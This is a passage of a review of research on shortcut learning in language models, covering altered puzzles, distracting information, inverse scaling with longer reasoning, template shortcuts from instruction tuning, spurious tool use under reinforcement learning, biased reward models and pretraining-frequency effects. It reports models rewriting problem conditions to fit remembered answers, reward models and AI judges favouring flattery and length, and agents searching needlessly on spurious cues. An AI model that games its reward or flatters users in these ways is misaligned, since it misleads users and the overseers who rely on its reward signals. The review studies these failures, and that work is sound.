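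The human results don't answer this objection as well as they seem to. They show that the altered riddles make sense to most readers, but a reader can suspect a misprint only if they know the original. Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, so the comparison leaves out those most likely to make the same correction. The football version of the chameleon puzzle doesn't settle the matter either, because a model that was correcting misprints would also do better there, with no famous original to restore.

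In one example from Jang and colleagues, the prompt states that the problem is not a Tower of Hanoi problem, after the famous puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model treats the statement as a typo and solves the Tower of Hanoi anyway. In another, a pair of rabbits is "permanently infertile", and a reasoning model changes this to "temporarily" so that it can apply the Fibonacci sequence. These examples fit the objection's account of what happens, but they make it a weaker excuse because neither phrase looks much like a typo. Even when a typo is plausible, a model can say that it suspects one and answer both versions. Repeating these tests with a note that the wording is intentional would be useful, because a model that was only correcting typos should then stop changing the problem.

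The objection doesn't apply to GSM-NoOp. A model that subtracts five small kiwis isn't restoring the original question, which didn't mention small kiwis. A more likely shortcut is to use every number given, which works for most school problems. But some of the added clauses are ambiguous. One question asks how much more a customer's bread costs than their muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a reader could reasonably wonder whether to leave out the donated items.

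### Success on unpublished problems

Some language models solve new problems that they are unlikely to have memorised, which suggests that they do more than match patterns, despite their failures on altered problems. With eight people, about 10²⁴ different knights-and-knaves puzzles are possible, so a freshly generated one is very unlikely to be in a model's training data. Without fine-tuning, the best ordinary models that Xie and colleagues tested solved only 11% of these puzzles, but o1 solved 86% of them and 67% of puzzles with 18 people. FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems that the research organisation Epoch AI keeps mostly unpublished, is a much harder test of whether models can solve problems they haven't memorised.

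o1's result counts against the broad conclusion that Mirzadeh and colleagues drew from grade-school problems in 2024. It says much less about altered puzzles. An unpublished problem has no well-known solution, so a model has to work one out, and nothing familiar competes with its reasoning. In an altered puzzle, a remembered solution is available and wrong. A model can be excellent at the first and still fail the second if it doesn't check whether the solution it remembers fits the conditions. The fine-tuned models in the knights-and-knaves experiment had both the method and the memorised answers, on a much smaller scale.

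o1 was also in the group of models that did well on famous puzzles and often failed the unpuzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 86% on the altered riddles suggests that a strong model can mostly avoid such errors. A more direct test would give the same model famous puzzles, their altered versions and the same logic in an unfamiliar setting, with equal time to reason about each.

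## Longer reasoning and distracting information

A model that wrongly reuses a remembered solution might detect the mistake if it reasoned for longer, because it could check the solution against the problem's conditions. But longer reasoning also gives it more chances to use irrelevant information. Step-by-step prompting had mixed effects on language inference, and reasoning models still failed many altered puzzles. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues tested the effect of length directly by varying how long the same models reasoned.

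The researchers tested nine reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek R1 and the two newest, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In the controlled set-up, they gave the model a budget of reasoning tokens in the prompt and told it to use them all. For OpenAI's models, they used the built-in settings of low, medium and high effort. In the natural set-up, they asked for step-by-step analysis without mentioning a budget. They collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. They then compared the accuracy of the shortest answers, the second shortest and so on, so that every rank covered the same questions.

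### A counting question with distractors

The simplest task begins with a sentence like "You have an apple and an orange", adds one to five distractors, and ends by asking how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. The distractors are details such as a 46% probability that a cat weighs 325 grams, or a piece of Python code that suggests another way of counting.

In both set-ups with the maths distractors, Claude Opus 4 scored nearly 100% when it reasoned very little and 85% to 90% when it reasoned for longer. In the natural set-up with five distractors, DeepSeek R1 scored 70% on its shortest answers and 30% on its longest, but it showed no such drop in the controlled set-up. o3 was steadier, perhaps partly because it wrote less. The Python distractors lowered Opus 4's score to about 80% in the controlled set-up, while o3 started lower and improved with more reasoning.

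Distractors had this effect only if they looked like part of the problem. Statements about philosophy or cognitive biases lowered accuracy by at most about 2 points. In their reasoning, the models often considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractors, trying to use everything in the prompt. The models that subtracted the small kiwis in GSM-NoOp may have done the same. However, longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on GSM-IC, an older set of school maths problems with irrelevant details. Those details were easier to dismiss, and the models wrote fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens on these problems.

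Familiar wording could mislead the models too. In one question, a room of n people has a 50.7% chance of containing at least two who share a birthday, and the models had to say how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but the models recognised the Birthday Paradox and tried to apply its solution. In the controlled set-up, Opus 4 and R1 did worse on such questions as they reasoned for longer. Adding distractors raised accuracy, most clearly for o3, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

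### Predicting grades

The grades task is closer to how spurious features appear in ordinary datasets. Gema and colleagues asked the models to predict the grades of 500 students from a public dataset, using facts such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress level. Study time was the best predictor, and its correlation with the real grades was 0.73.

When Opus 4 had no example students, its grade predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress as its reasoning budget grew, and its errors increased. Sleep and stress are plausible causes of good or bad grades, but they predicted little in this dataset. A model without data can only judge features by their plausibility, and longer reasoning seems to have produced more plausible reasons to count sleep and stress.

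Adding 8 or 16 students with their real grades to the prompt reduced every model's error. With these examples, Opus 4's predictions followed study time more closely at every reasoning budget, and longer reasoning no longer made predictions worse, except for o3-mini. The models often based their predictions on the most similar example students. The examples supplied evidence against the spurious features, much as counterexamples do in fine-tuning.

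### Harm from size and harm from length

Longer reasoning might also do harm on tasks where larger models do worse. Gema and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 nine tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize in the controlled set-up. Accuracy mostly stayed flat or improved with longer reasoning. For example, Sonnet 4 got better at answering questions that redefined a symbol, such as π = 462. On one task, which asks for an unusual ending to a well-known phrase, Sonnet 4 did worse with reasoning than without it, but reasoning for longer made no further difference.

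The two kinds of scale therefore have different failures, and a task that reveals those of one may not reveal those of the other. The evidence is limited to three models, and some of the tasks had become too easy to be informative. For instance, all three models scored above 98% on a test of the logical rule modus tollens.

### Irrelevant documents and chat histories

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) used more realistic distractors in *Lost in the Noise*. They took 2,766 questions from 11 existing benchmarks covering answering from documents, reasoning, alignment and tool use. Before each question, they added random documents, an unrelated chat history, or text that resembled the question but didn't help answer it. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of the look-alike text, and the researchers removed any that contained or changed the answer. The table shows average scores for five of the seven models.

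| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Unrelated chat | Look-alike text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

Lee and colleagues highlight the last model's 81% drop, from 32.4 to 6.3, but this figure depends heavily on the kind of average. They use the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down sharply, and this model's score on one tool benchmark fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average of its 11 scores still fell by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8. The effect also varied a lot between benchmarks. With look-alike text, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on a test of combining facts from several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on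 competition maths.

On four of the benchmarks, the researchers ranked five answers per question by reasoning length, as in the natural set-up. Without distractors, longer answers were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on the other two. With look-alike text, longer answers were less accurate on all four. Models also wrote more, and answered less accurately, when a distractor resembled the question more closely. Longer distractors did not lead to longer answers, so the time needed to process extra text doesn't explain the longer answers.

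Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, larger models were generally somewhat harder to distract, though there was little gain above 8 billion. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) found the opposite in the same family when the distractors were instructions inside a reference text that the model was supposed to treat as information. Without written reasoning, the share of tests passed fell from 66.0% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 37.6% for the 235-billion-parameter model. Models that are better at following instructions may also follow more of the ones they should ignore. Turning on reasoning helped only some of the models.

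### Does the length cause the errors?

Models tend to reason longer and make more mistakes on harder questions. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern in both reasoning and non-reasoning models. If a model answers easy questions in 500 tokens with 95% accuracy and hard ones in 5,000 tokens with 40% accuracy, its long answers will be much less accurate than its short ones, even if changing their length would not affect whether any of them was correct. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) gives this explanation for its finding that wrong answers on visual reasoning benchmarks were usually longer.

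Gema and Lee and their colleagues compared answers to the same question, which removes differences in difficulty between questions. But a mistake can also make an answer longer. *Re²* (2026) collected 128 answers per problem and found that longer answers were less accurate even on the same problem. The longer answers typically contained an early error, such as a wrong approach, and the model rarely recovered however much it wrote. In its study of programming problems, *SEER* (2025) mentions another possible cause of lower accuracy, which is that very long answers can reach a length limit before they are complete.

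The effect of length also depends on how difficult the question is. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared each answer's length with the lengths of correct answers to the same question. On questions that the model sometimes solved, accuracy was highest for answers that were about as long as the average correct answer or slightly shorter, and lower for answers that were much shorter or longer. Length made little difference to accuracy on the easiest and hardest questions.

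Gema and colleagues' controlled set-up is better evidence about cause, because the researchers set the same reasoning budget for every question. The table shows how many of the nine models clearly got worse or better as reasoning grew longer. The rest showed no clear trend.

| Task | Controlled: worse | Controlled: better | Natural: worse | Natural: better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting with maths distractors | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
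| Counting with Python distractors | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Grades without examples | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Logic puzzles | 0 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

In the logic puzzles, the model uses a list of clues to work out which person has which job, position or other property. All nine models were less accurate in their longer natural answers, but none clearly got worse when the researchers raised the reasoning budget, and four improved. Most likely, the models reasoned longer because they were having trouble with a puzzle, testing one arrangement after another once they had gone wrong. R1's fall from 70% to 30% on the counting task may have a similar cause, since it appeared only in the natural set-up. Its longest answers may be the ones in which it had already started working on the distractors.

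The three Claude models provide the strongest evidence that longer reasoning itself can cause errors, because they got worse with maths distractors in both set-ups. The instruction to use every token could have led them to look for more to say, but it is unlikely to be the full explanation, because they also got worse in a third set-up, where the prompt made using the whole budget optional.

The same caution applies to Lee and colleagues' result on length, which comes from ranking natural answers. Distraction could have made those answers both longer and less accurate, so cutting them short might not help. All of these experiments use extra computation to extend a single line of reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that a system can instead sample several answers and vote, or search among partial solutions, and that these methods fail in different ways.

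### Brief answers from larger models

Another way to test the effect of length is to ask for shorter answers. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) compared 31 models with up to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks. On 115 problems (7.7%), models with at most 10 billion parameters did better than those with at least 70 billion, by 28.4 points on average. Hakim suspected that the larger models had introduced errors by explaining too much, and gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models with different prompts, including one that asked for brief answers. For maths, that prompt asked for a solution in under 50 words.

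| Prompt | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.4 | 40.2 |
| Brief explanation | 81.3 | 66.5 |
| Answer only | 69.5 | 61.7 |

With the brief prompt, the large models overtook the small ones on GSM8K and the science and maths part of MMLU. This reversal is based on very few questions, since the selected problems include only 13 from GSM8K and 11 from that part of MMLU.

The selection of problems also weakens the conclusion. Hakim chose the 115 because large models had done badly on them, and some of those failures were probably accidents of wording. Almost any new prompt would then tend to raise the large models' scores. The selection favored the small models, so a new prompt would tend to lower their scores, which may partly explain why they lost 15 points when asked for only an answer. Trying the brief prompt on the other 1,370 problems, or a neutral rewording on the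 115, would have helped separate this effect from the benefit of brevity.

The prompts also differed in more than length. The standard multiple-choice prompt ended with "Answer:", while the brief one asked for the letter of the chosen option. The scoring program marked unreadable answers wrong, so the brief prompt could have raised scores by making answers easier to read. The standard answers were also limited to 512 tokens, which could have cut off some of the longest. Two of the four "large" models had 32 and 67 billion parameters, below the study's own threshold.

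Even in these results, shorter responses weren't always better. The large models did worse when they gave only an answer than when they added a brief explanation. On reading comprehension, asking for brevity left the gap between large and small models almost unchanged, at about 24 points. Hakim suggests that these questions need longer explanations to connect different parts of the passage.

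## Shortcuts learned in instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning both change a pretrained model's weights, and either could teach even a large model new shortcuts, since pretraining doesn't correct bias in fine-tuning data. In instruction tuning, developers fine-tune the model on requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task repeatedly, and training strengthens what it did in the attempts that earned the most reward.

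### Sentence patterns as a clue to the subject

Some instruction-tuning datasets fit thousands of examples into a small set of sentence templates. If most geography questions share one grammatical pattern, a model can use the pattern to guess what kind of answer to give. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested for this with five versions of a prompt. For a question about Paris whose answer is "France", the versions are:

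- Exact training wording: "Where is Paris located?"
- Synonyms: "Whereabouts is Paris situated?"
- Antonyms: "Where is Paris undefined?"
- Nonsense with the same parts of speech: "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"
- Paraphrase with a different pattern: "Can you tell me where to find Paris?"

A model that still answers "France" to the antonym or nonsense version may be responding to the pattern instead of the meaning.

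In the main experiment, the researchers took three sizes of OLMo-2, an open model pretrained on about 3 trillion tokens, and fine-tuned them on 21,606 statements of facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern. Facts about countries, for example, followed the pattern "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". The models then completed new prompts that used either the pattern they had seen with that kind of fact or the pattern of another kind, such as book genres. The table shows the share of correct completions for the instruction-tuned models.

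| Prompt version | 1B, same pattern | 1B, other pattern | 7B, same pattern | 7B, other pattern | 13B, same pattern | 13B, other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Nonsense | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

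Size did not help when the pattern came from another kind of fact. With the exact wording, the 13B model lost 54 points, slightly more than the 1B model. Larger models handled paraphrases better, but the 13B model lost much of that advantage when the paraphrase belonged to another kind of fact. The base versions, which had no instruction tuning before the experiment, gave similar results.

The experiment shows that all three models learned the link between pattern and subject, but it probably exaggerates how easily a pattern overrides a clear request, because the test statements were deliberately neutral and didn't specify which fact was needed. For example, one model had to complete "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding". The expected answer was "Spain", but the model wrote "province". In training, that pattern had always introduced the type of thing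 something is, and nothing else in the sentence indicated that the answer should be a country.

The antonyms are also less clear-cut than the term suggests. In one, a place is "perceived to lack a superficial detachment" from its country, which hardly denies a connection. The models' low scores on nonsense prompts show that the words mattered as well as the pattern, so the answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" isn't typical of them.

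#### Could the models have memorised the answers?

A model that has memorised pairs such as "Paris" and "France" might answer "France" on seeing "Paris", regardless of the rest of the sentence. Shaib and colleagues point out that such a model should do equally well with the familiar and unfamiliar patterns. The OLMo-2 models did much worse with the unfamiliar one, so memorised pairs can't explain the main result.

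The tests on other trained models are harder to interpret. The researchers took tasks from FlanV2, a dataset built from fixed templates, and sorted the templates for each example by whether the model answered correctly. They treated templates that produced a correct answer as familiar and the rest as belonging to another domain, then compared the two groups using new wordings. When GPT-4o classified the sentiment of tweets, its accuracy on the synonym versions was 0.69 for the familiar group and 0.36 for the other. But because the templates were sorted by whether the model had succeeded on them, any sensitivity to wording could produce such a gap, even if the model had never linked a pattern to a subject.

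On a language inference task, Llama-4-Maverick showed almost no gap between the two groups. Its accuracy was 0.84 and 0.81 with synonyms, 0.53 and 0.53 with antonyms, and 0.60 and 0.56 with nonsense. Shaib and colleagues interpret this as memorisation of the examples and their answers. They may be right, but the model could also infer the task from the premise and hypothesis when the instruction makes no sense. Memorisation also doesn't fit the model's drop in accuracy from 0.67 to 0.22 on tweets with antonyms.

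The researchers could not confirm that GPT-4o or Llama-4 were trained on FlanV2, and they call these results speculative. They tested no reasoning models. They also report that reliance on sentence patterns can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Three methods of fine-tuning

The training method could affect which shortcuts a model learns from the same data. Shuieh and colleagues at Scale AI compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with DPO, which uses pairs of responses, and KTO, which uses responses labelled one by one. They tested Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three sizes for five of the nine datasets, with the spurious pattern in 10% or 90% of the training data. The test examples were more varied than the training data.

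| Spurious pattern in good responses | SFT, 10% | SFT, 90% | DPO, 10% | DPO, 90% | KTO, 10% | KTO, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: certain common words | 55.1 | 56.7 | 77.5 | 78.1 | 80.2 | 80.7 |
| Maths: answer between 1 and 5 | 53.8 | 64.3 | 78.7 | 77.9 | 80.0 | 75.1 |
| Documents: a date | 39.9 | 42.3 | 31.1 | 30.2 | 30.4 | 31.7 |
| Documents: answer late in the passage | 43.9 | 32.0 | 30.5 | 30.1 | 30.2 | 29.0 |
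| Documents: always "no answer" | 46.5 | 10.8 | 30.9 | 28.4 | 30.7 | 20.0 |

DPO and KTO already had an advantage on maths at 10%, and SFT already had one on documents, so these advantages are not much evidence of resistance to the spurious pattern. The change from 10% to 90% is more informative. Irrelevant words and dates made almost no difference, but accuracy under SFT collapsed when most of the training responses were "no answer".

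The largest model was no more robust in that case. The 70B model's score fell from 47.2% to 7.0% under SFT, below both smaller models, but only from 34.8% to 33.3% under DPO. Shuieh and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more robust overall but call the evidence inconclusive.

DPO may also have been stable because its training changed the models very little. The researchers ran SFT for three passes through the data and DPO for one, and SFT's learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) was about seven times higher. DPO's average accuracy on documents stayed between 28% and 31% whatever the spurious pattern, which is consistent with this explanation. A comparison with matched amounts of training would show whether DPO itself protects against shortcuts.

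### Agents that search when they don't need to

A language model agent, meaning one that can use tools, also has to decide when to use them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied whether reinforcement learning can tie that decision to an irrelevant cue in *Spurious Tool Use*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from a web search, and 500 maths problems, which usually benefit from running Python code. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, whichever tools the agent used.

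In each training run, the researchers added one cue to every factual question and to none of the maths problems. The cue was a label resembling an entry in a web index, a "reference" label, or an instruction to put the final answer between tags. They then gave the agent maths problems with and without the cue. The table shows how often, as a percentage, the agent searched the web on GSM8K and on DeepMath, the source of the training problems.

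| Cue in training | GSM8K, with cue | GSM8K, without | DeepMath, with cue | DeepMath, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index label | 40.1 | 0.9 | 22.6 | 2.7 |
| Reference label | 21.3 | 1.2 | 9.5 | 1.8 |
| Answer tags | 9.5 | 0.0 | 23.4 | 1.7 |

The web index label raised the search rate on GSM8K by 39.2 points. An agent trained on the same questions without cues searched only 1.4 points more often when the label appeared, so the label had little effect by itself. Accuracy was only 1.4 points lower with the label, so a developer who checked only final answers could easily miss the problem. The answer tags caused fewer needless searches on GSM8K, but accuracy dropped by nearly 12 points.

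#### Why code cues had little effect

The researchers also tried the reverse, adding cues such as a Python notebook header to all the maths problems. The three cues hardly changed how often the agent ran Python on factual questions. Two changed it by less than 1 point on questions like those in training. The third raised it by 5.2 points, but an agent trained without cues showed a similar increase of 4.1 points.

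Yang and colleagues propose that the difference arises because a cue becomes tied to a tool only when the agent has learned to use that tool reliably. During training, the agent's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%. Their explanation fits the training method, GRPO, which samples several attempts at each question and strengthens those with above-average rewards. If Python calls don't distinguish the successful attempts from the rest, GRPO won't systematically make them more frequent, with or without a cue.

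The code cues might instead have been too weak, so the researchers tested them on factual questions and tested the search cues on maths problems. The code cues raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, and the search cues had no meaningful effect on Python use. The shortcut therefore required a cue that suggested the tool, as well as learning the task, and the association between cue and tool must have come from earlier training. Pretraining seems to have made the shortcut easier to learn, because the model already connected a web index with searching.

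Yang and colleagues suggest that agents may become more vulnerable as they get better at using tools. The evidence is limited because the experiment compared one task the agent learned with one it didn't, and the two differed in other ways. A stronger test would train agents to different levels of skill on the same task. The study also used one 7B model, one run per setting and only 30 training steps, or about two passes through the data.

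Counterexamples helped, but many were needed. With the answer tags, the cue still raised the search rate on DeepMath by 11.7 points when 80% of the training questions that contained it were factual. The effect disappeared at 70%, but the exact threshold is uncertain because there was only one run at each level. Most of the RoBERTa models in the grammar experiments needed counterexamples in no more than 1% of their data, though they had much longer to learn from them.

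The researchers removed the shortcut by having another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each tool call was necessary. Each unnecessary call lowered the agent's score by 0.5 points, so a correct answer after two needless searches scored no higher than a wrong answer with no searches. The search rate on maths problems with a cue fell to 0.3% or less, and accuracy held up. The published results for this method cover only maths problems, which agents can do well on without ever searching. Consistency training made models ignore helpful suggestions as well as misleading ones, so these agents should also be tested on tasks that require searching.

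### Shortcuts in the reward itself

Many tasks have no answer that a program can check. Developers then often train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, and use its scores as the reward. The usual formula for the probability that response A beats response B is

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Two equally good responses should each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If extra length adds 1 point to a score, the longer response's chance rises to 73%. The language model can then get more reward by writing longer answers, whether or not they are better.

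*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured this with paired responses. A language model rewrote each response to add one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user or vagueness. It also rewrote the version without the feature, so that both would carry traces of rewriting. For each feature, three people compared the two responses in each of 100 pairs. The researchers tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and three large chat models acting as judges.

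The reward models' preferences differed from the majority human preference on 39.4% of the pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. Across the five features, the amount of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. List formatting was an exception. People preferred lists about as strongly as the reward models did, so the models' strong preference for lists is weak evidence of a shortcut.

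Some of the bias was already in the training data. When only one of two responses contained jargon, the people who labelled the data chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. Jargon was thus a very weak predictor of their choices, yet the reward models favoured it much more than people did in the controlled pairs. The chat models, which included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were also biased, preferring flattering responses about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

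The results for flattery differ between studies. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the reward models chose flattering responses slightly less often than people did. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, found that a standard 8B reward model's scores correlated with flattery and tone, and more strongly with length. They compared responses that differed naturally, so the flattering ones may have differed in other ways too. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that favoured flattery even though its training preferences came from a language model guided by written principles against flattery. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that reward models can also favour paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the question.

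#### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned the reward models on counterexamples, in which the worse response had the unwanted feature. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness but rose by about 4 points for flattery and 5 for lists, the two features that the models hadn't favoured more than people did.

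Ye and colleagues' method, PRISM, instead penalises any correlation between the reward and several features at once. It reduced the correlations with length, tone and flattery to nearly zero. But on the hardest part of RM-Bench, a test in which style can mislead a reward model, a model trained with PRISM chose the better response only 46.9% of the time, compared with 46.6% for a similar model trained without it. Guessing would give 50%. A correlation near zero across a whole test set therefore doesn't show that a model can ignore style when style is misleading.

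*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that penalizing length can shorten a model's responses as intended but still do harm. A 3B Llama model was trained with an 8B reward model, with up to 8 points of reward subtracted for every 100 tokens. At the highest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty caused neither the rise in confidence nor the fall in accuracy. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU stayed the same.

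The paper attributes the rise in confidence to shorter answers, which leave less room for expressions of doubt, and to reward models, which tend to favour confidence. The experiment used four runs per setting, so it gives good evidence that the penalty both raised confidence and reduced accuracy. It doesn't show that greater confidence caused the loss of accuracy, which was much larger than the rise in confidence.

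Reward-model features are also linked, so the side effects of penalizing one are hard to predict. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could in principle encourage flattery. But they found no significant change in flattery in their own training experiment.

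Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a correction that works from one that moves the problem to another feature. This is because the language model's responses change as it trains on the corrected reward, so the fixed set may no longer resemble them. Developers can tell the difference by training a model on the corrected reward, then measuring both the quality of its responses and other features, such as confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published correction methods that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with all of this evidence.

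## Tracing answers to pretraining data and to mechanisms inside the model

A model's answers can reveal a shortcut without showing where the model learned it or how the network carries it out. To investigate both, researchers can search the pretraining text, retrain a model on edited text, or measure and alter the network's internal activity. Searching the text finds only correlations, while editing the data or altering the network can show causation.

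### Frequent numbers and rare facts

A model that has learned to multiply should do about as well on 23 × 18 as on 24 × 18. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested this on GPT-J-6B and two smaller models whose pretraining text is public. They counted how often each number occurs in that text and compared the counts with the models' accuracy. GPT-J's average accuracy over multipliers from 1 to 50 differed by more than 20 points between 23 and 24.

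The table shows GPT-J's results with 16 solved examples in the prompt. The gap is its accuracy on the most frequent 10% of terms minus its accuracy on the least frequent 10%. For the conversions, frequency means how often the number appears near the time unit.

| Task | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 40.9 | 73.3 |
| Addition | 88.6 | 16.4 |
| Minutes to seconds | 58.4 | 82.7 |
| Years to months | 56.7 | 58.7 |
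| Decades to years | 100.0 | 0.0 |

Even the rarer numbers occur millions of times in the pretraining text, so the model had seen all of them often. The gap disappeared only for converting decades to years, which just requires adding a zero.

These results are correlations, and Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim. Frequent numbers are often small or round, and 10 × 18 is easier than 37 × 18 regardless of the training data. The models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters had smaller accuracy gaps between frequent and rare numbers, but they also got fewer questions right. A model that fails on every number has no gap, so the comparison doesn't show that larger models depend more on frequency.

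A model could work out an unfamiliar sum by following a procedure, but no procedure can produce a fact it has never read. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. The accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% with about 10 such documents to over 55% with 10,000. People who could see the source text did best on the rare questions, so those questions weren't harder in themselves.

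To test whether relevant documents in the training data improve accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice. For the second run, they deleted every relevant document for a sample of trivia questions, which removed about 30% of the training text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion, but changed little on questions that had few, which both models answered poorly. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which may explain part of the drop, though the researchers describe the general loss from shorter training as slight.

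Larger models answered more questions about rare facts correctly, but accuracy improved slowly with size. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of its parameter count. Extending that line to human accuracy gives over 10¹⁸ parameters, nearly six million times the size of the largest BLOOM. That extrapolation is too long to treat as a forecast, and the figure in the paper's introduction is 10¹⁵ instead. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), describes failures on rare knowledge that persist despite scaling.

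Combining more sources may not help much either, because a fact that is rare in one web collection is usually rare in the others. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each question in five text collections and found that the questions ranked similarly in each, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. But giving the model a passage that contained the answer removed the disadvantage of rare facts.

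### Documents that influence an answer

Counting documents requires deciding in advance which ones are relevant. An influence function instead estimates how much an answer's probability would change if a given document had counted slightly more in training:

I = −∇f(answer)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(document)

Here f is the log probability of the answer and L is the model's loss on the document. The symbol ∇ marks how each responds to small changes in the weights. H describes how sharply the loss over the whole training set curves as the weights change.

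Suppose the "model" is the average of ten numbers, and the average is 5. If one of the numbers is 14, the method predicts that removing it would lower the average by (14 − 5)/10, or 0.9. The true drop is 1, because the other nine numbers average 4. For a large language model, H is too big to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it too.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024) used this approach on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and 2.5 billion tokens of their pretraining text. Answers to different factual questions depended on mostly different documents, as expected if the model needs text about each particular fact. For three simple kinds of maths problem, a document that influenced one answer often had a similar influence on answers to other problems of the same kind. The most influential documents often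 demonstrated a method, using formulas or code. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning is closer to a general strategy learned from worked procedures than to retrieval.

Influence scores predict a causal effect, so they are weaker evidence than retraining the model and observing the effect. The text was also only a sample and may have left out influential documents. The finding is compatible with the frequency results, because a model can learn a procedure and still carry it out less reliably with rare numbers. Similarly, the reasoning model o1 learned to decode rare ciphers but remained more accurate when the answer was probable text.

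*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training models on abstract, structured data before ordinary language, code or maths improved the later training. The experiment does not show which documents an ordinary model relies on.

### Turning "chicken" into a cue for reasoning

A model may also fail to use a procedure it has learned. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies Olmo-3-7B, a base model with public training data. The model solved 42% of MATH-500, a set of competition-style maths problems. When the researchers started each response with a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay", it solved 78%. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 75% without that opening.

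The word "okay", which gives no information about how to solve a problem, opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in a late stage of the model's pretraining. To test whether this association caused the word's effect on accuracy, the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of that data and repeated the stage. Accuracy on responses that began with "Chicken" was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% after training on the original text. Responses that began with "Okay" were still about as accurate as those that began with "Chicken", probably because the model had learned the association with "okay" earlier in pretraining.

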